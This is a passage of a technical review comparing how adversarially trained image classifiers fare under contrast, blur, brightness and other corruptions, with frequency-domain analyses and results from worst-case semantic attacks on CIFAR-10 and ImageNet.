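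Kireev and colleagues break down the ImageNet-100 results by severity but not by corruption type, so accuracy on the contrast corruption may have fallen even though the average rose, as happened on CIFAR-10-C.

### Which differences matter

| | Rusak and colleagues | Kireev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,000 | 100 |
| Networks | ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | ResNet-18 |
| Training radius | As published | Chosen for corruption accuracy |
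| Clean accuracy lost | 14.7 points (ResNet-50) | 0.3 points (ℓ2) |
| Change in average corruption accuracy | About −10 points | +0.9 points (ℓ2) |

The training radius is the most likely explanation, because it is the only difference that researchers have varied on its own. On CIFAR-10, raising the ℓ∞ radius from 1/255 to 8/255 turned a clear gain in average accuracy into a slight loss.

The ℓ2 radii searched on ImageNet-100 were tiny, at most 0.2. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each value by about an eighth of an intensity level. The conventional ImageNet radius of 4/255 in ℓ∞ allows an ℓ2 change of up to 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1, which is about thirty times as large. The search over ℓ∞ radii went up to 4/255, but the best network lost only 0.1 points of clean accuracy, so its radius was probably much smaller.

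A larger radius usually lowers clean accuracy, so clean accuracy isn't really a separate explanation. The effect of the number of classes is harder to judge. Keeping only every tenth class removes many similar-looking alternatives, so a degraded picture has fewer plausible wrong labels. This should help standard and robust networks alike, so it probably doesn't explain why the effect changed sign. The denoising layer can't be the main cause of the losses, because the ResNet-50 did just as badly without one. Depth might matter, but neither study varied it separately on ImageNet.

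As on CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues checked their choice of radius on the benchmark's four extra corruptions. The best ℓ2 radius stayed the same, while the best ℓ∞ radius changed but still gave 47.7% accuracy on the 15 test corruptions. This is a fairly weak check because the extra corruptions come from the same families as the test ones.

The two results are therefore compatible. Adversarial training at a carefully chosen, very small radius can slightly raise average accuracy, while networks trained to withstand attacks of the usual size do much worse. The second result counts against the idea that adversarial robustness also makes networks stable, because the networks that better resist attacks are far less stable at low contrast.

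### How JPEG storage changes the results

Both studies used the ImageNet-C pictures that the benchmark's creators distribute, which are JPEG files. Ford and colleagues found that this compression affects the results by testing the same networks on the distributed files and on pictures they corrupted themselves and fed to the network without saving. In their example, a network labelled a noisy picture of a space shuttle correctly with 99% confidence before compression and called it a submarine with 52% confidence afterwards, although the two versions look almost identical to a person.

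They compared a standard Inception v3, an older ImageNet classifier, with one trained on Gaussian noise. These are the results for contrast:

| Contrast severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, uncompressed | 68.2% | 63.4% | 53.9% | 30.7% | 9.7% | 45.2% |
| Noise-trained, uncompressed | 66.5% | 60.6% | 47.6% | 17.3% | 2.8% | 39.0% |
| Standard, JPEG files | 62.5% | 55.6% | 42.0% | 16.2% | 3.4% | 35.9% |
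| Noise-trained, JPEG files | 63.9% | 57.3% | 42.4% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 35.8% |

Noise training lowers accuracy on low-contrast images by 6 points when the images are uncompressed, but not when they are JPEG files. With fog, it lowers accuracy by 6 points on uncompressed images and by almost nothing on the JPEG files. Someone who tested only on the JPEG files would conclude that noise training is harmless for contrast and fog.

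The loss disappears because compression lowers the standard network's accuracy on the contrast test by 9 points and the noise-trained network's by only 3. JPEG stores each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each. Lowering the contrast shrinks these amounts, so more of them probably round to zero, and the resulting picture has visible block edges and other artefacts. The noise-trained network seems to tolerate such artefacts better. On the benchmark's own JPEG corruption, it scored 63.6%, compared with 56.2% for the standard network.

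Ford and colleagues did not run this check on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 also tolerates compression well, losing only 4 points from its clean accuracy under JPEG corruption, compared with 22 for the standard network. Compression in the stored files therefore probably lowers the standard network's accuracy more. If so, the large losses on contrast and fog understate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on those corruptions. This is less certain at the most severe settings, where compression may erase so much of a faint picture that no network can recognise it.

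JPEG storage can't explain why the two ImageNet studies disagreed, since both used the JPEG files. It does complicate comparisons with CIFAR-10-C, whose images are uncompressed. The standard Inception network scored 40.3% on defocus blur without compression and 31.1% on the JPEG files, so defocus results on ImageNet-C partly measure tolerance of compression.

### Larger models and more training data

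Networks have grown much larger since these tests. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. The researchers drew a random brightness or contrast setting for each ImageNet picture rather than searching for harmful settings. They still report the results as attack success rates, meaning the share of pictures a model first labelled correctly but got wrong after the change.

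Their "contrast" change multiplies pixel values by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9. They describe the "brightness" change as adding a number between 0.3 and 1.7. Adding that much would turn most pictures nearly white, which doesn't fit the low failure rates, so they probably added the number minus 1, or multiplied pixel values by it.

| Model | Training pictures | Contrast failures | Brightness failures | ImageNet-C failures |
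|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 2.8% | 10.0% | 39.3% |
| ViT-L-16, a large transformer | 14 million | 4.6% | 11.8% | 21.3% |
| BEiTv2-B, a smaller transformer | 14 million | 1.3% | 5.5% | 16.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 | 400 million | 9.4% | 20.8% | 35.6% |
| CLIP EVA02-L-14 | 2 billion | 3.5% | 8.7% | 15.4% |

The ImageNet-C column averages the five severities over 19 corruptions. The study doesn't separate blur from the rest.

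Doing well on ImageNet-C evidently doesn't guarantee stability under brightness and contrast changes. The large transformer failed on ImageNet-C little more than half as often as the ResNet-50, but it did slightly worse on both brightness and contrast. The two largest DINOv2 models, self-supervised networks trained on 142 million pictures, had the lowest contrast failure rate, 0.8%. Some models trained on over a hundred times as much data did worse.

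Across all six kinds of test in the study, which also include geometric masks, changed backgrounds and artistic renditions, ten times more training data went with a failure rate 3.2 points lower. But the models with more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they got

failure rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training pictures) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

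where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. Ten times more data then lowers the failure rate by only about half a point, and a model ten times larger lowers it by 12.5. These figures describe a mixture of tests in which brightness and contrast play a small part, so they don't predict how either would respond to scale.

The study's "adversarially fine-tuned" networks don't help in judging adversarial training, because the researchers fine-tuned these ResNet-50s on pictures overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns, without searching for worst-case pixel changes, and tested them only on such patterns. The networks handled new shapes, sizes and rotations, but did much less well with new colours. The 36 models do show that a network can be very stable under random brightness and contrast changes without training against pixel attacks.

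### Agreement with human judgements

If adversarial training makes networks process images more like people do, it might also give them some of people's tolerance for faded or blurred images. Earlier experiments on small images gave some support to the premise that it makes networks more like people. When researchers built images that a robust and a non-robust network classified differently, people tended to agree with the robust network's label.

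Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, instead tested robust networks against each other. They used four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair, they searched for inputs to an image generator that produced pictures the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a total of 1,008 pictures.

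Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures built to make it disagree with another network. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants at least 85% of the time. The two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so exactly one agreed with each choice and their average had to be 50%. The informative result is that none of the four matched people clearly more often than the others.

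Seventeen other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, provide a fairer test. On average, they matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time on the same pictures. Robust networks therefore share only some of people's category boundaries. The experiment didn't vary brightness, contrast or blur, but it gives little reason to expect that a robust network will tolerate a faded picture just because a person does.

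## Frequency tests: why blur and contrast move in opposite directions

Adversarial training generally makes networks more stable under blur and less stable at low contrast. The usual explanation is that adversarially trained networks rely more on coarse patterns and less on fine detail. Blur would then do less harm because it removes fine detail, and a contrast change would do more because it mainly affects coarse patterns. Experiments support this explanation for blur, but it leaves much of the contrast effect unexplained.

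### What each transformation does to the spectrum

The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, each a regular pattern of light and dark stripes. A wave has a frequency (how often its stripes repeat), an amplitude (how strong they are) and a phase (where they fall). For one colour channel of an N × N picture,

F(u, v) = Σ x(h, w) · exp(−2πi(uh + vw)/N)

where the sum runs over all pixels (h, w), and u and v count how often the wave repeats down and across the picture. The size of F(u, v) gives the wave's amplitude and its angle gives the phase. At u = v = 0 there are no stripes, and F(0, 0) is simply the sum of all the pixel values.

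Ignoring clipping, the transformations have simple effects on these waves:

- Adding b to every pixel adds b · N² to F(0, 0) and changes nothing else.
- A contrast change multiplies every F(u, v) by c, except F(0, 0), which stays the same.
- Blur multiplies each F(u, v) by a number H(u, v), which is 1 at zero frequency and falls towards 0 at high frequencies. For Gaussian blur, H = exp(−2π²σ²f²), where f is the number of repeats per pixel.
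- A sharpness factor of s multiplies each F(u, v) by s + (1 − s) · H(u, v), where H belongs to the smoothed copy.

The table shows the multipliers for vertical stripes in a 32-pixel picture:

| Repeats across the picture | Contrast, c = 0.5 | Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | Sharpness factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.46 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.92 |

Lowering the contrast shrinks every wave by the same proportion, but most of what it removes is coarse, because coarse waves are the strongest in natural pictures. Amplitude in photographs is very roughly proportional to 1/frequency, so halving the contrast removes about eight times as much amplitude from the wave with one repeat as from the wave with eight. The Gaussian blur in the table instead removes between four and five times as much from the finer wave as from the coarser one.

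*How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (Chan, Ong and Tan, 2022) scored the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C by how strongly their energy is concentrated at low frequencies. Fog scored 12.9, contrast 12.1, brightness 12.0, defocus blur 7.5 and Gaussian noise 3.6. Contrast scored well above defocus blur, as the formulas predict, but almost the same as brightness.

### Adding noise at chosen frequencies

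*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared three CIFAR-10 networks: one with standard training, one trained on Gaussian noise and one with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's scores match those in Ford and colleagues' test to within a tenth of a point, so it is probably the same public network, trained at 8/255.

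The researchers added a single wave to each picture, with an ℓ2 size of 4, and measured the error rate on 1,000 test pictures. They repeated this for every frequency to map which ones caused each network the most errors. The changes are large. If the size of 4 applies to each colour channel, a typical pixel value moves by 4/32 of its full range, or about 32 intensity levels.

The standard network made many errors at all frequencies except the lowest. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. Training on Gaussian noise had the same two effects, including on ImageNet, where Yin and colleagues had no adversarially trained network to test.

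The next test used random noise, filtered to a band of frequencies and then rescaled to an ℓ2 size of 8 in each channel. Without the rescaling, a wider band would also have meant more noise. The narrowest low-frequency band contained only the zero frequency and its eight neighbours. With noise from that band, the standard network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two networks. With high-frequency noise, the other two did far better than the standard network.

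Pixel attacks show the same shift. Successful attacks on the standard network spread across all frequencies, while those on the adversarially trained network were concentrated in low frequencies.

### Putting a filter in front of the network

Adversarial training changes many things about a network at once, so Yin and colleagues isolated the effect of frequency by training networks without attacks but with a fixed filter on the input. The low-pass filter kept 15×15 frequencies out of 32×32 on CIFAR-10, and 45×45 out of 224×224 on ImageNet. The high-pass filter removed only one row and one column of the frequency grid, including the zero frequency.

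| | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass | ImageNet, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 69.8% | 62.1% | 69.2% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
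| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 90.6% | 74.9% | 50.2% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |

The best evidence for the frequency explanation is that removing fine detail with a low-pass filter is enough to make a network behave like a typical adversarially trained one, doing better on blur and worse on contrast and fog. On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced the accuracy lost relative to clean images from 11.7 points to 1.7 under defocus blur, but increased it from 14.0 to 23.2 at low contrast.

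The blur result makes sense because the filter has already removed most of the detail that blur would remove. The contrast result is harder to explain, because a network that uses only low frequencies still receives the right pattern at low contrast, though a fainter one. Fine detail may provide extra evidence that helps when the whole image is faint.

On ImageNet, though not on CIFAR-10, the high-pass filter raised accuracy on contrast and fog. The filter removes the picture's mean, which contributes to the constant that faded evidence has to outweigh in the linear example from the theory section. Removing the mean might therefore help, but this test can't confirm that because the filter also removes other low-frequency waves.

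### The regression on high-frequency share

Yin and colleagues then looked for a general rule. For each corruption C, they computed the share of its energy at high frequencies:

share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

Here H is a high-pass filter that keeps 27×27 of the 32×32 frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at every frequency, so its high-frequency share is about (27/32)², or 71%. An additive brightness change has a share of zero. For a contrast change, the share is the same at every severity because c cancels.

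They plotted each network's change in accuracy, relative to the standard network, against this share and fitted a straight line. The line rises for adversarial training, Gaussian noise and the low-pass filter, meaning that these networks gain more on finer corruptions. It falls for the high-pass filter.

The result for contrast is less certain than the others. The adversarially trained network scored 5 points below the standard network here but 15 points below Ford and colleagues' standard network, perhaps because of different preprocessing. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, low contrast reduced accuracy from its clean level by less for the adversarially trained network (10.3 points) than for the standard one (14.0). Kireev and colleagues' networks, which differ only in training radius, are better evidence that adversarial training increases sensitivity to contrast.

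### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency were all that mattered, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network from low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", random noise whose typical strength at each frequency matches that of the fog corruption. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with this noise and tested it on actual fog:

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
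|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, and by 28 points at the highest, even though the training had made the network more resistant to single low-frequency waves, as intended.

Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine patterns more easily than coarse ones because natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies. They also trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures, and accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

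Averaged over the five severities, the network trained on fog noise scores 75.5% on fog and the one trained on ordinary Gaussian noise scores 71.9%, against 90.0% for standard training. The two kinds of noise have very different spectra, but training on either lowers the score by a similar amount. A simpler explanation may be that both teach a network to disregard patterns added to the picture.

### Fading is not noise

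The spectrum of a change shows how strong the change is at each frequency, but not how it lines up with the picture. That alignment matters a lot for contrast, because lowering contrast only subtracts a fraction of the picture's own pattern, which weakens every wave in the picture and adds nothing new.

In a picture made of a coarse wave of amplitude 4 and a fine wave of amplitude 1, halving the contrast leaves amplitudes of 2 and 0.5, still in the ratio of 4 to 1. Noise with the same spectrum instead adds waves of amplitude 2 and 0.5 to the original picture at random positions. The coarse wave grows to 6 if its stripes line up with those of the noise and shrinks to 2 if they are exactly opposed. Usually the alignment is somewhere in between, and the stripes also shift. Noise therefore distorts the pattern, whereas lowering the contrast only makes it fainter and can be undone exactly, apart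 from rounding and clipping.

Raising the contrast to 1.5 and lowering it to 0.5 produce changes that have the same energy at each frequency and differ only in sign. The same is true of smoothing a picture with a sharpness factor of 0 and sharpening it with a factor of 2. If only the energy at each frequency mattered, both changes in each pair would have the same effect. Under the margin argument, the effects can differ, because higher contrast strengthens the evidence. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C can't be used to test this because they include neither raised contrast nor sharpening.

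Brightness is a second counterexample. Brightness and contrast have almost the same low-frequency score, and in CIFAR-10-C they change images by similar distances. Yet in Kireev and colleagues' tests, adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 increased the accuracy drop from low contrast but not from brightening. Ignoring clipping, the obvious difference is that only low contrast shrinks the differences between pixels.

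Shrinking margins therefore explain the effect of contrast better than frequency does, at least in the form of the linear example, where a constant term outweighs the weakened evidence. Frequency still seems to affect how much evidence a network has to begin with, as the low-pass filter shows, and it is enough on its own to explain the effect of blur.

Phase may help separate contrast changes and Gaussian blur from noise, because the first two alter only the amplitudes of a picture's waves, while noise also alters their phases. In *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022) built training pictures that combined the amplitudes of an attacked picture with the phases of the original, or the reverse. At the highest corruption severity on CIFAR-10-C, an 18-layer ResNet trained only on ordinary pictures had an accuracy of 80.9%. Adding pictures with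 attacked amplitudes raised this to 84.9%, and adding pictures with attacked phases raised it to 82.9%. At the lowest severity, adding attacked amplitudes made no difference, and adding attacked phases lowered accuracy by about 2 points. These are averages over all the corruptions, so the gain on contrast could be large, small or negative.

### Steering a network towards low or high frequencies

A more direct test is to change a network's preferred frequencies during training and see whether its accuracy on blur and contrast follows. Chan and colleagues did this through the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows where small changes to the picture matter most. They took the gradient's Fourier transform and computed a score that, in one dimension, is

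B = M₁^α₁ · M₂^α₂ · … · Mₙ^αₙ

where M₁ to Mₙ are the amplitudes from the lowest frequency to the highest, and the exponents fall evenly from 1 to −1. Amplitudes of 4, 2 and 1 give 4¹ · 2⁰ · 1⁻¹ = 4. Doubling all three also gives 4, so the score measures the balance between frequencies and not the size of the gradient. Adding a term to the training loss then pushes the score up or down.

The networks were 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, with all adversarial training at 8/255. "Steered" means trained with the extra term.

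| | Standard | One-step adversarial | One-step, steered high | One-step, steered low | Multi-step adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| Brightness | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| Contrast | 75.1% | 44.1% | 50.9% | 42.0% | 41.2% |
| Fog | 86.2% | 63.0% | 67.2% | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Defocus blur | 81.6% | 73.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 75.5% |

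Chan and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between low and high frequencies. Steering the one-step network towards high frequencies does raise its accuracy on contrast and fog, and steering it towards low frequencies raises its accuracy on blur, but the sizes of the effects complicate this interpretation.

Steering the network towards high frequencies recovers only 7 of the 31 points that one-step training lost on contrast, and repeated runs differed by 3 to 4 points. Chan and colleagues report that the steered network relies strongly on high frequencies, so if a preference for low frequencies had caused the contrast loss, steering should have recovered most of it.

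The unsteered one-step network had learnt to resist only the one-step attack, and a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 0.01%. Defocus blur lowered its accuracy by 11.4 points from its clean level, almost the same as the standard network's 11.5, so it had gained no stability under blur. But low contrast lowered its accuracy by 40.7 points, compared with 18.0 for the standard network. Steering it towards low frequencies raised its accuracy under the stronger attack to 46.3% and cut the drop from blur to 3.8 points, but the drop from low contrast hardly changed, at 38.0.

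So a network can become very sensitive to contrast without becoming more stable under blur or more robust to attack. This is hard to reconcile with the frequency explanation, which attributes the blur gain and the contrast loss to the same preference, or with any version of the margin argument that treats sensitivity to contrast as a side effect of robustness. However, one-step training often produces some robustness before it collapses, so this network's contrast loss could be left over from that stage.

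Other ways of restricting frequencies don't produce the expected trade-off either. In *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization*, Guo and Ouyang (2020) let a 20-layer ResNet learn which frequencies to block in each convolutional layer. The network blocked 69% of them in the first layer listed and under 2% in the last. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 86.8% on fog, from 70.9% to 73.4% on contrast and from 50.4% to 57.3% on impulse noise. Clean accuracy rose by only half a point, so most of these gains come from reduced sensitivity to the corruptions, although some may be due to chance. Guo and Ouyang conclude that the method reduces the weakness at low frequencies that adversarial training causes, but they didn't show this, because the rows for adversarial training and Gaussian noise in their results are blank. The experiment does suggest that accuracy on noise can improve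 without getting worse on contrast.

*Frequency Regularization* (2025) found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, made a network depend more on low frequencies. As expected, the network was then more robust to lost resolution. But it did worse than the unpenalised network under Gaussian noise, even though a low-frequency preference is supposed to help most with that corruption.

### Margins and activations at different frequencies

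In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the margin separately for different frequencies. They searched for the smallest change within each narrow frequency band that would alter a network's answer. On ImageNet, a standard network had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were fairly even across the spectrum, which suggests that the network used fine detail as well as coarse.

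Adversarial training increased the margins on both datasets, especially at high frequencies, even though the attacks used in training on CIFAR-10 had hardly any energy there. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that small changes to the training images in some directions can make a network stop using features in very different directions. That would help explain why a training radius of 0.01 is enough to lower accuracy at low contrast.

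Adversarially trained networks can have larger margins at low frequencies and still be weaker there in the tests by Yin and colleagues, who added large random waves and counted errors instead of measuring margins. A network may withstand every small low-frequency change and still make more mistakes when the change is large. A margin for a whole frequency band also doesn't give the distance to the boundary in the particular direction that fades a picture towards grey.

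Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also show that stability under blur depends directly on training data. They removed all but the lowest quarter of the frequencies from CIFAR-10 pictures, which blurs them heavily. A 121-layer DenseNet with standard training scored 93.0% on ordinary pictures and 27.5% on the filtered ones. The same design trained only on filtered pictures scored 88.5% on filtered pictures and 89.7% on ordinary ones. This second network had never learnt to use fine detail, so its accuracy was similar with or without it.

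*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) found something similar in a 20-layer ResNet adversarially trained at 8/255. Removing three-quarters of the frequencies from its input lowered clean accuracy only from 76.7% to 74.2%, and raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 43.1% to 46.1%. Its first-layer filters were also smoother than those of a standard network.

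Huang and colleagues also measured the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency content in the first layer's output. It rose from 1.01 to 2.03 during standard training and from 1.00 to 6.36 during adversarial training. They take this as evidence of attention to low frequencies. However, they define low-frequency content as the average alone and high-frequency content as all variation around it, so the ratio can't show a preference for coarse patterns over fine ones. It may be more relevant to contrast. If most of the first layer's output is constant and little of it varies with the pattern in the picture, fading the picture shrinks the smaller, varying part, much as in the linear example. Later layers could still remove the constant, so the ratio is only weak evidence for this explanation.

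### Transformers and other recent networks

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which combine the outputs of small local filters. Transformers compare patches from across the image, and they may use frequencies differently. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) found in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* that transformers rely more on phase and low frequencies than convolutional networks do.

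In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues attacked images, removed their high frequencies and then gradually restored them. In standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the attack returned. In standard transformers, accuracy began to fall at low and middle frequencies. Adversarially trained convolutional networks were also affected by the low and middle frequencies of an attack.

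Sensitivity to low frequencies doesn't seem to be enough to make a network fail at low contrast. If it were, standard transformers should do badly there. Chen and colleagues didn't test contrast, but when Zimmerli and colleagues changed contrast at random, some transformers failed less often than the convolutional ResNet-50 and others more often, although the models' training data differed greatly.

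Results for vision-language models conflict. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that small low-frequency changes barely move CLIP's features, while changes at middle and high frequencies move them a lot. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise caused about the same instability. In its tests, attacks limited to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time, and attacks limited to high frequencies succeeded 82% of the time. The conflict may come partly from what the two papers measured, since a shift in features doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

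Adversarial training still reduces sensitivity to high frequencies in recent tests, such as the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Whether this change causes the robustness is a separate question. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied convolutional networks that had become more robust without adversarial training, by learning to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. Across these networks and their controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on a band of middle frequencies and 0.87 with reliance on very low ones.

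Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on those bands by scrambling the phases of all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Relying on the middle band made networks less robust, despite the near-perfect correlation. Training networks to rely on low frequencies made them slightly more robust at best, even though it shifted their frequency preferences much further than imitating the brain had.

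## Worst-case tests: searching for the most harmful brightness or contrast

The tests above measured accuracy at fixed or random settings of brightness and contrast. When the evaluator instead searches for the most harmful setting for each picture, adversarially trained networks are more sensitive than standard ones to brightness as well as contrast.

### Searching for one number

Measured worst-case accuracy depends heavily on how many settings are tried. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network with standard training and a clean accuracy of 88.6%. They added a random constant between −0.4 and 0.4 to all the pixel values of each picture. When they tried 10 constants per picture, the network classified 57.8% of the pictures correctly under all 10. With 100 constants, this fell to 44.4%, and to 42.6% when they drew the constants more often from near the ends of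 the range.

An evaluator who can compute the network's gradients doesn't have to guess. Hsiung and colleagues treat the brightness constant, b, as the quantity to optimise. One step of their search is

b ← Π( b + η · sign(∂ℓ/∂b) )

where η is the step size and Π keeps b within the allowed range. For an attack that multiplies the pixel values by a factor a, the step has the same form. The chain rule gives the two derivatives:

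∂ℓ/∂b = Σ gᵢ

∂ℓ/∂a = Σ xᵢ · gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the altered value of pixel i, and the sums exclude pixels clipped to 0 or 1.

For example, a picture might have three pixels with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and loss gradients of 3, −1 and −1. The gradients sum to 1, so brightening raises the loss, and the attack increases b from 0 to 0.05, the step size in the ten-step test. Weighted by the pixel values, the gradients sum to −0.8, so the attack lowers the factor a from 1 to 0.925. A pixel attack would raise the first value and lower the other two, and all three changes would increase the loss. A brightness attack has to move all three the same way, so their effects partly cancel. This is why a network can lose all its accuracy to a tiny pixel attack and still withstand a much larger change in brightness.

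Li and colleagues also tried a search that repeatedly nudged the constant up or down and kept whichever change raised the loss more. Even with 100 starting points, this search was less effective than sampling near the ends of the range. It left the same CIFAR-10 network with 50.8% accuracy, about 8 points higher than sampling did. They suspect that maximising the loss sometimes leads the search to settings where the network still classifies the image correctly.

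### Five semantic attacks in sequence

Hsiung and colleagues combine five semantic attacks with these ranges:

- hue: any shift around the colour wheel
- saturation: a factor between 0.7 and 1.3
- rotation: up to 10° either way
- brightness: adding a constant between −0.2 and 0.2
- contrast: multiplying all pixel values by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3

Each attack works on the picture that the previous one produced, so the order matters. Adding 0.2 to a pixel of 0.5 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, but multiplying first gives 0.85. Five attacks have 120 possible orders. To avoid trying them all, the combined attack keeps a table of weights with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each attack. It builds a blended picture in which every attack contributes at every position according to its weight, and uses the gradient of the loss to increase the most harmful weights.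 It then rescales the table so that each row and column sums to 1, and uses an assignment algorithm to turn the table into a single order. The combined attack updates the order up to five times and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the picture.

Most of the networks in the study were public ones, with standard training or some form of adversarial training. The others were trained for the study with its own method, generalised adversarial training. This method takes a network that has already had ℓ∞ adversarial training and continues training it on pictures altered by all five semantic attacks and a pixel attack, with seven search steps for each. Training from scratch this way was unstable.

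The table shows results for 50-layer ResNets under the five semantic attacks, with no pixel noise. The last column is accuracy under the scheduled order divided by clean accuracy.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Random order | Scheduled order | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.2% | 59.7% | 44.2% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial | 87.0% | 31.5% | 21.3% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, generalised | 82.3% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 80% |
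| ImageNet, standard | 76.1% | 31.2% | 20.6% | 27% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ adversarial | 62.4% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 14% |
| ImageNet, generalised | 60.0% | 43.5% | 38.9% | 65% |

Lower clean accuracy explains little of the gap between standard and ℓ∞ adversarial training. If the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had kept the same share of its clean accuracy as the standard one, it would have scored about 40%, but it scored 21.3%. The pattern was the same in the WideResNet-34 network. Three versions with different kinds of ℓ∞ adversarial training scored between 7.9% and 9.8% on CIFAR-10 under the scheduled order, while the standard version scored 29.9%.

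A stronger search lowers such figures further. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used the same five attacks but let each appear more than once, with its range split between the repeats, such as two rotations of up to 5° each. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this search succeeded on 49.1% of pictures, compared with 35.5% for the original method. Some of the extra success may come from side effects of repetition, such as the slight blur caused by rotating a picture twice.

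### Brightness and contrast on their own

The combined results are a poor guide to the effects of brightness and contrast because hue causes so much of the accuracy loss. On ImageNet, the hue attack alone lowered the standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 50.9%, nearly half the drop caused by all five attacks together. Shifting hue across the full colour wheel can turn a red fire engine green or blue, a much bigger change than a modest brightening.

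Hsiung and colleagues report each attack separately in an appendix. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified pictures that each attack caused the network to misclassify, so they are already adjusted for differences in clean accuracy.

| Network | Clean | Under brightness attack | Under contrast attack | Lost to brightness | Lost to contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, standard | 95.2% | 92.1% | 93.7% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
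| CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, ℓ∞ adversarial | 87.0% | 77.0% | 79.9% | 11.7% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, generalised | 82.3% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34, standard | 94.0% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34, TRADES | 84.9% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 18.2% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34, generalised | 83.4% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
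| ImageNet ResNet-50, ℓ∞ adversarial | 62.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, generalised | 60.0% | 57.7% | 58.1% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

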